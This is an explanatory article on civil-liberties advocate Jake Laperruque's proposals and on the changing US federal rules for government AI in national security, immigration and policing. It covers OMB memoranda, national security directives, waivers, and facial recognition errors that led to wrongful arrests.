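# Jake Laperruque on rules for government use of AI in national security and law enforcement

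## Who Jake Laperruque is and which federal AI rules he addresses

Jake Laperruque is an American policy advocate who works on government surveillance and on the rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in policing, border control and intelligence. He works at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit in Washington, where he is deputy director of the Security and Surveillance Project. He was previously senior counsel at the Constitution Project, part of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, according to Just Security's author page *Jake Laperruque*. Before that, he was a fellow at the Open Technology Institute and clerked for the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. An older biography, New America's *Jake Laperruque*, adds that he clerked there for Senator Al Franken and was a fellow at CDT from 2013 to 2015, working on subjects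 including National Security Agency surveillance and police body cameras.

His fullest statement on government AI is the *Testimony of Jake Laperruque* (2024), which he gave to the House Homeland Security Committee on May 22. He later answered written questions from the committee's chairman.

### Careless AI as a security problem

Laperruque argues mainly that careless government use of AI damages security as well as liberty. He asked the committee to imagine a system that generates investigative leads but was trained on selective or biased data. Investigators would chase bad leads while real dangers went unattended. He also described a facial recognition system that raises false alarms so often that staff stop taking them seriously and underreact to a real threat. Both cases are hypothetical, although for the second he cited a 2019 report in the British newspaper The Independent, with a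 headline figure of 96% for wrong identifications.

This argument applies only to AI that works badly. A system that accurately identifies protesters in a crowd doesn't produce false leads, so wasted effort is no reason to restrict it. For such cases, Laperruque relied on an argument about the "arms race" that people often invoke when discussing government AI. He pointed to China, Russia and Iran, whose governments have used AI to suppress dissent, oppress marginalized groups and expand surveillance, and he warned the United States against rushing ahead only to copy them. He told the committee that winning the race "requires deployment in a manner that reflects and advances America's constitutional values", and that the fastest and broadest buildup would not be enough. He also argued on practical grounds that, with the public anxious about AI, the government can secure the trust of Americans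 and allies only by showing that the technology works and respects rights.

The argument depends on that redefinition of winning. Someone who measures the race by military and intelligence capability can accept everything he said about authoritarian governments and still put speed first. President Trump came close to that position in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while competitors deployed AI with little regard for civil liberties. It also promises acceleration "in line with American values", so the dispute is largely over which rules those values require.

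Laperruque wanted concrete rules. He offered seven principles for responsible use, but testified that safeguards must do more than tell agencies to follow broad principles and hope they show restraint in each case.

### The federal rules since 2023

Most of the concrete rules have come from presidents and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. There are separate rules for ordinary government AI and for AI in a "national security system". The legal definition of such a system, at 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(6), covers government information systems that involve intelligence activities, codebreaking, military command or weapons, or that handle classified information, but not routine administrative software such as payroll. The definition applies to individual systems rather than whole agencies, so a department such as Homeland Security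 can have AI under both sets of rules.

| Instrument | Who issued it | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden, October 30, 2023 | Federal agencies, including OMB, which had to write rules for agency AI | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| M-24-10 | OMB, March 28, 2024 | Federal agencies, except for AI in national security systems; intelligence agencies were free of its risk practices | OMB rescinded it on April 3, 2025 |
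| The 2024 security memorandum (NSM-25) and its Framework | President Biden, October 24, 2024 | Intelligence agencies, and other agencies when they use AI in national security systems | President Trump rescinded the memorandum and "associated guidance" on June 5, 2026 |
| M-25-21 | OMB, April 3, 2025 | The same agencies as M-24-10, with the same two exclusions | In force |
| NSPM-11 | President Trump, June 5, 2026 | The Department of War (formerly Defense), intelligence agencies, and others with a national security role | In force |

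OMB wrote M-24-10 under Executive Order 14110, and Biden issued the 2024 security memorandum to fulfil another section of the order. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains that the order's repeal did not address what agencies had already done under it. M-24-10 therefore lasted until April 2025, and the security memorandum until June 2026.

None of the five is a statute, and a later president can withdraw any of them. Both national security memoranda also state that they create no rights enforceable in court. Against this background, Laperruque asks Congress to add statutory safeguards for AI that poses significant risks to civil rights and civil liberties. He calls agency rules "an essential first step".

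### How M-24-10 worked

Laperruque's testimony addressed M-24-10, a 2024 memorandum by OMB director Shalanda Young titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It required agencies to first review each current or planned use of AI and decide whether it belonged in a regulated category.

A use of AI was "rights-impacting" if the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity that had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; on equal opportunities, for example in housing or employment; or on access to critical government services. A use was "safety-impacting" if the AI's output could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

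An appendix listed purposes that OMB presumed to fall into these categories. For law enforcement, the list included identifying suspects, forecasting crime, matching faces, tracking vehicles with license plate readers and monitoring social media. For immigration, it included assessing the risk posed by travelers and using biometrics to determine border access. Every agency had to have a chief AI officer, and only that officer could decide that a listed use did not meet the definition. The officer had to base the decision on a documented risk assessment of the particular system and report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

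Suppose a border agency wanted to use face matching to help decide who may enter the country. Under the appendix to M-24-10, that use was presumed to be rights-impacting, so the agency had to follow the "minimum practices", the steps the memo required for AI affecting rights or safety. It had to write an impact assessment that compared the expected benefits with the risks and examined the quality of the data. It had to test the tool in conditions as close as possible to those at the crossing, and someone outside the development team had to review the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency could not use the tool. Once the tool was in use, staff had to monitor it, review it at least once a year, and train its operators. They also had to describe it in plain language in the agency's AI use case inventory, a yearly public list, as far as they could without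 exposing sensitive information.

Agencies had further duties when they used rights-impacting AI. They had to check whether the tool performed significantly worse for some demographic groups and mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. They also had to consult affected communities, notify people when the AI led to an adverse decision about them, and, where practicable, offer human review and let people opt out of the AI in favor of a human. Agencies did not have to offer the opt-out for AI they used solely for criminal investigations.

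Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put all this in place, and after that they had to stop using AI that did not comply. An agency that could not feasibly meet the deadline for a particular use could ask OMB, before October 15, for a single extension of up to one year. Alternatively, its chief AI officer could issue a written waiver exempting a specific use from one or more of the practices.

### Laperruque's verdict and the 2024 security memorandum

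Laperruque called M-24-10 "an important step forward" and said it should serve as a baseline for the national security memorandum that the Biden administration was then preparing. In the same passage, on internal governance, he credited OMB with useful direction on how agencies should organize decisions and oversight. Elsewhere in the testimony, he cited the rule that agencies must stop using AI if they cannot reduce its risks to an acceptable level. OMB had issued the memo only two months earlier, and the compliance deadline was six months away, so there was little evidence yet of how agencies would apply it.

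The baseline recommendation addressed a gap in M-24-10, which did not cover AI in national security systems. Five months later, the administration filled the gap in roughly the form Laperruque had asked for. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) ordered a separate Framework as a "national security-focused counterpart" to M-24-10, to be as consistent with OMB's policies as was feasible and appropriate. The Framework had to identify prohibited uses and set minimum practices for "high-impact" ones, and agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and keep annual inventories of high-impact uses. The companion text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, placed every federal use of AI under either the Framework or M-24-10 and its successors, though each set of rules had exemptions.

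### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of American "dominance" in AI, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). OMB responded with M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

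M-25-21 kept many of M-24-10's requirements. It merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI", but kept the test of whether the output is a principal basis for a consequential decision. Agencies must still have chief AI officers and publish inventories. They must also still test high-impact AI before deployment, complete impact assessments with an independent reviewer, monitor the system, train operators and provide human oversight. The grounds for a waiver are worded identically. Brookings found the continuity between the two policies more striking than the change, which is fair for the administrative structure. Brookings also described public disclosure of waivers as new, but M-24-10 had already required agencies to publish a summary of each one.

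The dropped protections are mostly ones for people affected by AI decisions. M-25-21 does not require agencies to notify people of adverse decisions or to let them opt out. It also lacks M-24-10's specific requirement to test for and mitigate disparities between demographic groups, although impact assessments must still cover effects on civil rights and any plans to address unlawful discrimination. Agencies no longer have to consult affected communities, but they must give end users and the public a way to submit feedback "where appropriate". People may still be able to get human review and appeal, but this helps them less if they never learn that AI played a part in the decision.

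M-25-21 also made it easier for a use to fall outside the category. Under M-24-10 the presumption applied when AI controlled or "significantly influence[d]" a listed activity, but under M-25-21 the AI must be a principal basis for the decision. The immigration entry now covers risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking access to the country and no longer names biometric border access or migration forecasting. Those uses can still qualify under the general definition or another entry, such as the one for biometric identification in law enforcement. An official below the chief AI officer can now document that a listed use is not high-impact, and OMB sees that determination only if it asks. Limited pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they meet certain conditions.

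Agencies had 365 days from April 3, 2025 to document their compliance, so the deadline passed on April 3, 2026.

### What NSPM-11 rescinded, and what has replaced it

M-25-21 did not change the national security track. Fourteen months later, NSPM-11 ended the Biden rules on that track with one sentence that "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance." The sentence does not name the Framework, but the 2024 security memorandum had ordered its creation, so the natural reading is that "associated guidance" includes it, along with the guidance that departments had to issue for their own national security systems.

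The rescission took effect immediately, but NSPM-11 gave OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a replacement policy for governing AI in national security systems, with implementation and reporting requirements. The memorandum is dated June 5 in the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), so the deadline was September 3, 2026. As of early December, no such policy appears to have been published. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* is a separate document on the cybersecurity of national security systems.

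Officials may have finished the policy and kept it internal. Biden's memorandum required the Framework to be public to the extent feasible and lawful, but NSPM-11 does not require this of the Framework's successor. In the meantime, the Constitution, existing statutes and any surviving agency policies still apply. NSPM-11 also bars using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", though the surveillance clause adds little protection where the law already permits the surveillance.

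NSPM-11 calls for the new policy to be as consistent as possible, "to the extent appropriate", with rules for ordinary government AI, such as M-25-21. Laperruque recommended a similar approach in 2024, with the civilian rules as the starting point for the secret ones. But the civilian rules he had in mind still included notice of adverse decisions, an opt-out and testing for demographic disparities.

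## What the rules exempt for national security and law enforcement

Laperruque did not go through M-24-10's exemptions in his testimony, and he does not appear to have published an assessment of the 2024 security memorandum or NSPM-11. But all three are relevant to his request to use M-24-10 as the baseline for national security AI. How much protection that baseline would provide depends on what M-24-10 itself exempted and how closely the Framework followed it.

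### The exemptions in M-24-10

The broadest exemption covered AI "being used as a component of a National Security System". The exemption depended on how an agency used the software, so the same product could be exempt in one system and regulated in another. Young pointed to existing guidelines for such systems at the Defense Department and intelligence agencies.

Intelligence agencies had a further exemption that applied even outside national security systems. They did not have to determine which of their uses affected rights or safety, follow the minimum practices, or publish an inventory, though OMB encouraged them to adopt the practices. These agencies, listed in 50 U.S.C. § 3003, include the CIA, the National Security Agency, and the intelligence elements of law enforcement bodies such as the FBI.

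The Defense Department received a narrower exemption. It had to apply the minimum practices to AI outside national security systems, but instead of listing each use, it had to publish yearly totals, including how many uses affected rights or safety and how far they complied with the practices. If law or government-wide policy prevented a civilian agency from sharing the details of a use, the agency could also include that use in a total instead of listing it. In M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President kept the Defense Department's exemption but did not repeat the requirement to publish totals.

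M-24-10 had no general exemption for law enforcement, but it loosened particular practices. A footnote let agencies delay notice of an adverse decision where telling the person immediately would be "inappropriate or impractical", as in an active investigation. It suggested that an agency might disclose its use of AI before a defendant's trial, but set no deadline. A defendant might learn of the AI in time to challenge it, but someone whom investigators wrongly flagged and never charged would have no trial to prompt the disclosure. M-25-21 has no such footnote because it does not require agencies to notify people.

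The ACLU, a civil liberties group, welcomed the broad range of uses that M-24-10 presumed to affect rights or safety, but objected that the exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections. This criticism applies most strongly to national security, where whole systems and agencies were exempt. Police tools outside the exempt national security systems still had to pass an impact assessment and real-world testing.

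### What the Framework banned and what it regulated

Unlike M-24-10, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) banned some uses outright. In national security systems, agencies could not use AI to:

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legally protected rights, such as free expression;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
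- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex, disability or religion;
- infer people's emotions from data about them, unless there was a lawful and justified reason;
- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometrics alone;
- estimate casualties and collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on someone's immigration classification or entry to the country;
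- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers;
- remove human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The wording limited several of these bans. An agency tracking protesters could argue that it was not acting "based solely" on the protest if it also suspected them of an offense. The bans on "unlawfully" suppressing speech or disadvantaging people added little to existing law.

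Other sensitive uses were "high-impact", and agencies could pursue them if they followed minimum practices. The category covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to, among other things, national security, civil liberties, privacy or safety. The Framework presumed that certain uses qualified, including identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when this could affect the person's liberty, job or immigration status. It also adopted M-24-10's whole list of presumed uses, but only for activities that occurred in the United States, affected "U.S. persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents) or bore on immigration.

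These practices came close to what Laperruque had asked for. As under M-24-10, agencies had to assess a tool's risks and benefits, test it in realistic conditions, check for disparities between demographic groups where applicable, train operators and provide human oversight. But they needed an independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable" and did not have to consult affected communities.

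The larger gap was that the Framework required notice of adverse decisions and a route to human review only for federal personnel and people with federal job offers, and even then with qualifications. It therefore required an agency to notify an employee who lost access to classified information partly because of AI, but not a traveler whom the same agency classified as a suspected terrorist.

Laperruque had also testified that the government should prohibit some uses of AI, such as profiling or risk scoring that tries to predict whether a person will commit crimes. M-24-10 contained no such prohibition, and the Framework did not ban this use either. It treated the prediction of criminal offenders as high-impact, through the list it took from M-24-10, and so allowed it with safeguards.

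### Who can waive the safeguards

M-24-10, M-25-21 and the Framework all let an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice for a particular system. The officer has to assess the system's risks and find in writing that the practice would either increase overall risks, such as those to safety or rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The Framework added "exceptionally grave damage to national security" as a third ground. None of the three documents explains what makes an impediment unacceptable.

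Under M-24-10, an officer could also waive the right to opt out of AI by showing that opting out would cause the agency "undue hardship". This test is easier to meet because the hardship does not have to affect critical operations.

| | M-24-10 and M-25-21 | The Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | None, but the officer must recertify the waiver each year | One year, renewable |
| Required consultation | "Other relevant officials" | Civil liberties and privacy officers, or other relevant officials |
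| Report outside the agency | To OMB within 30 days | To the president's national security adviser within three days |
| What the public sees | A summary of each waiver, where law and policy allow | The yearly number of waivers |

The Framework was stricter inside the government and less open to the public. It also limited waivers to the minimum practices, so an officer could not waive a ban. Under all three documents, the agency reports its decision but does not need anyone else's approval.

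OMB received objections to this arrangement before it issued M-24-10. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB's published reply to public comments, records a concern that chief AI officers would have too much discretion. Commenters proposed publishing waivers, reviewing them periodically, limiting their duration or abolishing them. In response, OMB added the yearly certification and the public summaries but set no time limit on waivers. In *Request for Comments* (2023), its submission on the draft, CDT asked OMB to clarify when agencies could grant waivers and to have inventories show whether a use had one.

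Laperruque did not discuss waivers, but his testimony gives a reason to distrust them. He told the committee that "self-policing often proves insufficient" for protecting civil liberties in national security. He argued that even ideal internal guidelines need independent checks so that the agency they govern cannot roll them back. A waiver lets an agency roll back its rules for one system at a time. Under both M-24-10 and M-25-21, the official who grants the waiver is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. Outsiders can criticize the written reasons and published summaries, but only after the agency has made its decision.

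### One face-matching tool, three users

Suppose three government agencies use the same software, which compares a photograph with a database and returns likely matches. An immigration officer photographs someone on the street to identify them. An FBI counterterrorism team searches for a suspect in the United States. An analyst at an intelligence agency tries to identify a foreigner abroad from a stored image.

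| User | Governing rule in December 2024 | Governing rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration officer, on an ordinary agency system | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
| FBI team, on a national security system | The Framework | NSPM-11 |
| FBI team, on an ordinary system | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
| Intelligence analyst, on a national security system | The Framework | NSPM-11 |

M-24-10 listed "one-to-many" biometric matching in public places as presumptively rights-impacting, so the December 1 deadline for the minimum practices applied to the immigration officer's search. M-25-21 has a similar entry, but its presumption is narrower.

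It is harder to tell whether the rules cover a search run at a desk from a file photo. Both memoranda list biometric identification "in law enforcement contexts" without specifying whether this includes civil immigration enforcement. CDT had warned in 2023 that the draft did not clearly cover some uses of AI by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which investigates both civil and criminal violations. It cited a report that ICE had used facial recognition on the driver's license photographs of one in three American adults. OMB's final list covered biometric checks for border access, but not every biometric search by an immigration officer.

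The rules for the FBI team's search depend on whether it used a national security system and whether the team belonged to one of the bureau's intelligence elements. On a national security system, the search fell under the Framework, which presumed it to be high-impact because M-24-10's list included identifying criminal suspects. The Framework's bans applied immediately, but agencies had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to start following its minimum practices. So in December 2024, the immigration officer's agency had to have its safeguards in place, but the FBI did not yet. On an ordinary system, the FBI had to meet the same December 1 deadline as the immigration agency, unless the team belonged to an intelligence element, in which case neither M-24-10's minimum practices nor the Framework's applied. M-25-21 leaves the same gap today.

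The analyst's search counted as an intelligence activity, so the Framework covered it. M-24-10's list did not apply to it, because the search took place abroad and did not concern a U.S. person or immigration. The search also did not identify anyone in real time. Unless the match helped classify the person as a terrorist or other threat, the agency had to decide for itself whether the search met the general definition of high-impact.

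Since June 2026, NSPM-11 has governed the FBI's national security systems and the analyst's. It has no list of high-impact uses and sets no minimum practices for them. Any detailed limits would have to come from the replacement policy, agencies' own rules or a classified annex that the White House also ordered to be produced within 90 days. The only waivers in NSPM-11 itself concern vendors. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, but lets agency heads make exceptions for up to a year.

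NSPM-11 requires AI use to be consistent with the Constitution and with laws protecting "the privacy of American citizens". The Constitution and some statutes also protect noncitizens, but the reference to citizens is narrower than the approach in M-24-10. When a commenter asked for M-24-10 to explicitly protect people regardless of immigration status, OMB replied that it had deliberately not limited the memo by who was affected.

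### Systems with a slight security purpose

As the FBI example shows, an agency can move a tool from one set of rules to the other by changing the system it runs on. Some commenters told OMB that the definition of a national security system was too broad. They feared agencies could exempt systems with a trivial ("de minimis") security purpose and so shield AI used in policing and immigration. The statutory definition gives some basis for this fear, since it covers systems whose function, operation or use "involves" intelligence activities and sets no minimum share.

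Commenters also asked about "dual-use systems", such as a face database that border officers and intelligence analysts both search. Some wanted OMB to state that M-24-10 covered these systems except when an intelligence agency was the user. Others wanted OMB to remove the exemptions for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies altogether.

OMB declined, mainly on legal grounds. Executive Order 14110 stated that OMB's guidance "shall not apply" to AI used as a component of a national security system, and left such AI to the forthcoming security memorandum. The Advancing American AI Act, one of the statutes behind M-24-10, did not cover the intelligence agencies, and its inventory requirement did not apply to the Defense Department. OMB added that agencies could not lightly designate a system as a national security system, because federal law limits the grounds for doing so and the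 designation brings strict cybersecurity controls.

The legal argument explains why OMB could not extend its own memo. It does not show that the president was right to set that limit, and it includes no test for dual-use systems. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed that obstacle, but M-25-21 kept the exclusion.

The point about cybersecurity still holds, although in June 2026 the White House replaced the two directives, from 1990 and 2022, that OMB had cited. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*, civilian agencies that run national security systems must now meet standards comparable to those of the military and intelligence agencies. This makes it burdensome to relabel an ordinary system merely to avoid the AI rules. The burden deters an agency less if it already has a secure system and only needs to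 add a face-matching tool to it.

OMB's summary of the comments gives no example of an agency that had exploited the definition, and outsiders would struggle to find one. In July 2024, more than a dozen groups, including CDT according to SpaceDaily, wrote to Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and another official asking for strong safeguards in the coming memorandum. Their letter, the Brennan Center's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), credited M-24-10 with "important progress" but complained that little was known about the AI in use despite pledges of transparency.

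The worry therefore remains a risk in the design of the rules, with no documented case. The risk is more serious than it was in 2024, when a system that left the civilian rules came under the Framework. A system that leaves them now comes under a policy that the public cannot read, if officials have finished writing it.

### The case for flexibility

Biden administration officials argued that slow adoption of AI was itself a danger. A senior official warned that failing to adopt AI could expose the country to "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China", according to Tech Policy Press' *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy*. Another told reporters that the aim was to speed up adoption "in a smart way, in a responsible way", SpaceDaily reported.

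This reasoning supports some power to waive safeguards. For example, an agency searching for a hostage might need a face-matching tool before an independent reviewer has finished evaluating it. The hostage could die if the agency refused to use the tool, and staff could check each match by hand until the review is done.

Some observers thought the 2024 documents had found a workable balance. Breaking Defense (2024) described them as regulating sensitive uses without hindering rapid progress, and noted that waivers had to be in writing and reviewed every year. In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, Igor Mikolic-Torreira of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology presented the Framework as a way to align government AI with American values. He noted that the memorandum also ordered reviews of hiring and purchasing rules to make adoption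 easier.

NSPM-11 gives speed much more weight, directing agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called this a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations credited parts of the memorandum, criticized others and set out what Congress should do next. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) was harsher, saying that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

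The hostage example supports waiving a known rule, with a written reason and an end date, but it does not support the present situation, in which national security systems have no published rule at all. NSPM-11 does keep one safeguard that Laperruque considers essential to security, a requirement that agencies test and evaluate their AI. The White House gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard testing and evaluation methods. Such tests could show that a face-matching tool returns too many false matches, but they would not determine whom an agency may search for with a tool that works.

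## What safeguards he wants for AI that affects people's rights

Laperruque's seven principles cover both whether an AI system works and what an agency may do with it. He says the first five are mainly meant to make AI accurate and effective. The sixth protects people's rights even when the AI works well, and the seventh covers transparency and oversight.

### The seven principles

Laperruque starts with proper training data. Inaccurate data produces a flawed system, and accurate data can do the same if it is unrepresentative. His example is facial recognition software that was trained disproportionately on white and male faces and misidentified women and people of color far more often.

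Laperruque wants independent experts to test an AI system before an agency buys it and regularly afterwards, because the agency can't always spot a poor algorithm or skewed training data itself. He wants them to use methods that other experts can review. He also wants the tests to use real-world scenarios and the same settings that staff will use, because software that scores well when it reports only strong matches may not do well once an agency sets it to report weak ones.

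The third principle is to use AI only for what it was designed to do, because even a well-tested system fails if an agency gives it poor data or the wrong task. Laperruque pointed to tools that analyze social media posts but have trouble with slang and sarcasm. A border agency that relied on one might mistake a traveler's joke for a threat.

Laperruque's fourth principle calls for trained staff and human corroboration to protect against "automation bias", people's tendency to assume an automated system is right even when other evidence contradicts it. He told the chairman that AI is very reliable in some situations and offers only small bits of insight in others, according to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025). Staff need training to tell the difference. Human review can also catch results that someone has maliciously tampered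 with. He would require a person's approval before an agency uses AI to take an action that may affect someone's rights, such as targeting them for surveillance.

His fifth principle, internal governance, guards against risky purchases and uses of AI for which nobody is clearly responsible. High-level officials would have to approve the riskiest ones, and legal, civil rights and privacy staff would take part in decisions from development to deployment. Agencies would evaluate a vendor's model before awarding a contract, and the contract would require the vendor to report enough information for the agency to keep checking the model's performance.

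The sixth principle is to safeguard human rights and constitutional values, starting with an assessment of whether a system risks bias or rights violations. The seventh is transparency and oversight, for which he proposes new institutions.

### Bans, specific rules and statutes

Laperruque would apply the accuracy principles to all AI and add protections where AI helps decide whom to investigate, watch or arrest. He told the committee that the Department of Homeland Security's damage assessment software poses little or no risk to civil liberties, while its facial recognition, phone analysis and automated targeting systems pose very significant risks.

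He wants a ban on some uses, such as predicting whether a person will commit crimes. In his written answers to the chairman, he said that predictive policing had undermined due process and endangered innocent people, citing news investigations of such programs. Representative Yvette Clarke explained at the hearing that part of the problem is the historical police data, which records where police were active and what people reported and so doesn't give an accurate picture of crime. A model trained on this data can send officers back to the same neighborhoods.

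The ban as he worded it covers predictions about individuals, but companies also sell forecasts about places. In *Fighting Pre-Crime?*, Spitler (2026) writes that the technology company Palantir has marketed its Gotham platform to police by assuring them that it can pinpoint potential crime locations. Laperruque's criticism of predictive policing was broad enough to include such products, but he did not say whether he would ban them or only regulate them. He did tell the committee that the government should prohibit the use of facial recognition against peaceful protesters.

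When an agency can reduce a system's risks, Laperruque wants concrete rules for that technology and how staff use it. For example, he says agency guidelines on facial recognition should address image quality and strictly regulate any changes to a photo before the search. A general instruction to use AI responsibly leaves officers to decide whether a photo is too blurred to search with or whether they may redraw a suspect's closed eyes, and conscientious officers could disagree.

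He also wants Congress to turn effective agency rules into law and add to them as the public learns more about how agencies use AI. His argument that agencies shouldn't be able to undo their own limits grew stronger in 2025, when OMB replaced M-24-10 and thereby removed protections at many agencies at once without a vote in Congress.

States have moved faster than the federal government to limit facial recognition. In a 2019 report for POGO, his former employer, Laperruque and a task force found "practically no laws" limiting facial recognition surveillance, even though police could use it to search databases containing photos of half of American adults. In *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, Laperruque (2025) counted fifteen states that limited police use by the end of 2024. In *States can—and should—regulate AI in criminal justice*, Bains, Chohlas-Wood and Kinsey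 (2026) call state legislatures the natural bodies to set such limits. That is a good argument for local policing, but a state generally can't regulate how the FBI or ICE operates. Laperruque told the committee in 2024 that no federal law or regulation governed law enforcement's use of facial recognition.

### A facial recognition search from photo to arrest

Laperruque chose facial recognition as his case study because the government had used it for about a decade and outside researchers had been able to test it. A detective might use facial recognition, for example, to identify a thief from a security camera image.

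The search depends first on the quality of the image. Poor light, low resolution, a bad angle or a covered face make a reliable match less likely. These conditions vary by degree, so no clear line separates usable photos from unusable ones, and the detective has to judge how much to trust the result. At the hearing, Laperruque contrasted a close, well-lit photo from a driver's license office or a booking room with one taken on a phone from a distance or at night.

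Immigration agents now often use facial recognition in difficult conditions. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that ICE and other Homeland Security personnel use an app called Mobile Fortify while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. The app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images.

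If the image is poor, the detective may alter or replace it, so the software compares features that the suspect may not have. Laperruque cited a 2019 article by James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, who wrote that the department had used editing software to substitute a generic feature when a suspect's eyes were closed or tongue was out. The department could also mirror one half of a face to fill in the other. In one New York case, a detective thought a suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, and the police searched with photos of Harrelson.

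Next, the algorithm compares the image with the photos in a database. A 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that evaluates these systems, found that some of them misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Laperruque attributed this mainly to unrepresentative training data. The figure describes the worst systems of 2019 and does not measure current ones.

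The system's settings then determine what the detective sees. According to a 2019 FBI privacy assessment, the bureau's system returned between two and fifty photos, depending on the searching agency's choice, with a default of twenty. If the twenty photos show different people, at least nineteen are not of the thief. If the thief isn't in the database, all twenty are wrong, but the detective still receives a full list. In *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), CDT's president cited a similar practice in Oregon, where sheriff's deputies received five candidates for every search and did not see the software's confidence score for each.

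At the last step, automation bias can lead the detective to treat a candidate as a suspect. The software picked photos that resemble the thief, so one is likely to look convincing. The detective needs evidence that doesn't depend on the resemblance, such as a phone record that places the person near the shop, because otherwise the police may arrest someone for looking like the thief.

### The wrongful arrests

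*Senators Explore AI in Criminal Investigations and Prosecutions* (Gilani, 2024) describes how Detroit police made this mistake in a case of stolen watches. The software matched a photo from the store to Robert Williams, and officers arrested him for a theft he had not committed. According to Givens, Randal Reid spent six days in a Georgia jail after another misidentification.

A more recent case lasted much longer. Police arrested Angela Lipps at her Tennessee home on July 14, 2025, after AI linked her to a bank fraud case in North Dakota. She stayed in jail until December 24, when a judge dismissed the charges, according to Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*. She left jail in the North Dakota winter wearing the summer clothes she was arrested in.

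Laperruque listed job losses, large legal bills and mental health problems among the lasting effects of such arrests. He believes the known cases are a small share of the total, because police often conceal their use of facial recognition. He also thinks some innocent people have probably gone to prison, through wrongful convictions or plea bargains. The secrecy makes this plausible but hard to check. The known cases show that the failure happens, but nobody knows how often, because there is no reliable published count of searches and the arrests that followed.

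These three cases also began with state or local investigations, which M-24-10 did not govern, so they are indirect evidence about federal agencies. Laperruque addresses federal agencies more directly in *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All in Danger*. He disputes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's claim that citizens and others lawfully in the country will be free to go after a brief encounter with immigration agents. Laperruque argues that a facial recognition error could determine whether agents detain them.

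### Five rules for facial recognition

Laperruque endorsed five rules that CDT had already recommended, and he referred the committee to Givens's 2023 testimony for the details.

| Rule | What it would require | Would better accuracy remove the need for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants | A judge finds probable cause that the person to be scanned committed a crime, with limited exceptions such as identifying victims | No |
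| Serious-crime limit | Police use facial recognition only to investigate serious offenses | No, though there would be fewer errors in minor cases |
| Disclosure to people arrested | Police tell them that facial recognition played a part | No |
| Testing and accuracy standards | Independent experts test software in field conditions, and police use only the most accurate, with no variation between demographic groups | No, because only testing can show that a system is accurate |
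| Limits on reliance | Police do not arrest anyone or take other action on a match alone | Partly, but poor images would still cause errors |

Police could meet the warrant rule without knowing a suspect's name, because the judge would need evidence only about the person in the image. A clear image of someone stealing watches would probably be enough, but a photo of someone holding a sign at a march would not. The rule would do little to prevent an arrest like Williams's, where police had a real crime and a photo to search with. Its main purpose is to stop police from cataloging people who have done nothing illegal.

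Givens based the serious-crime limit on federal wiretap law, which has had one for more than 50 years. She argued that the limit would prevent police from using facial recognition to target people selectively for petty offenses. It would also keep the technology out of minor cases, where a mistaken match is least likely to get careful scrutiny.

Disclosure would let defendants challenge the match, the quality of the image or the legality of the search. It would not help someone officers stopped and questioned because of a false match but never arrested.

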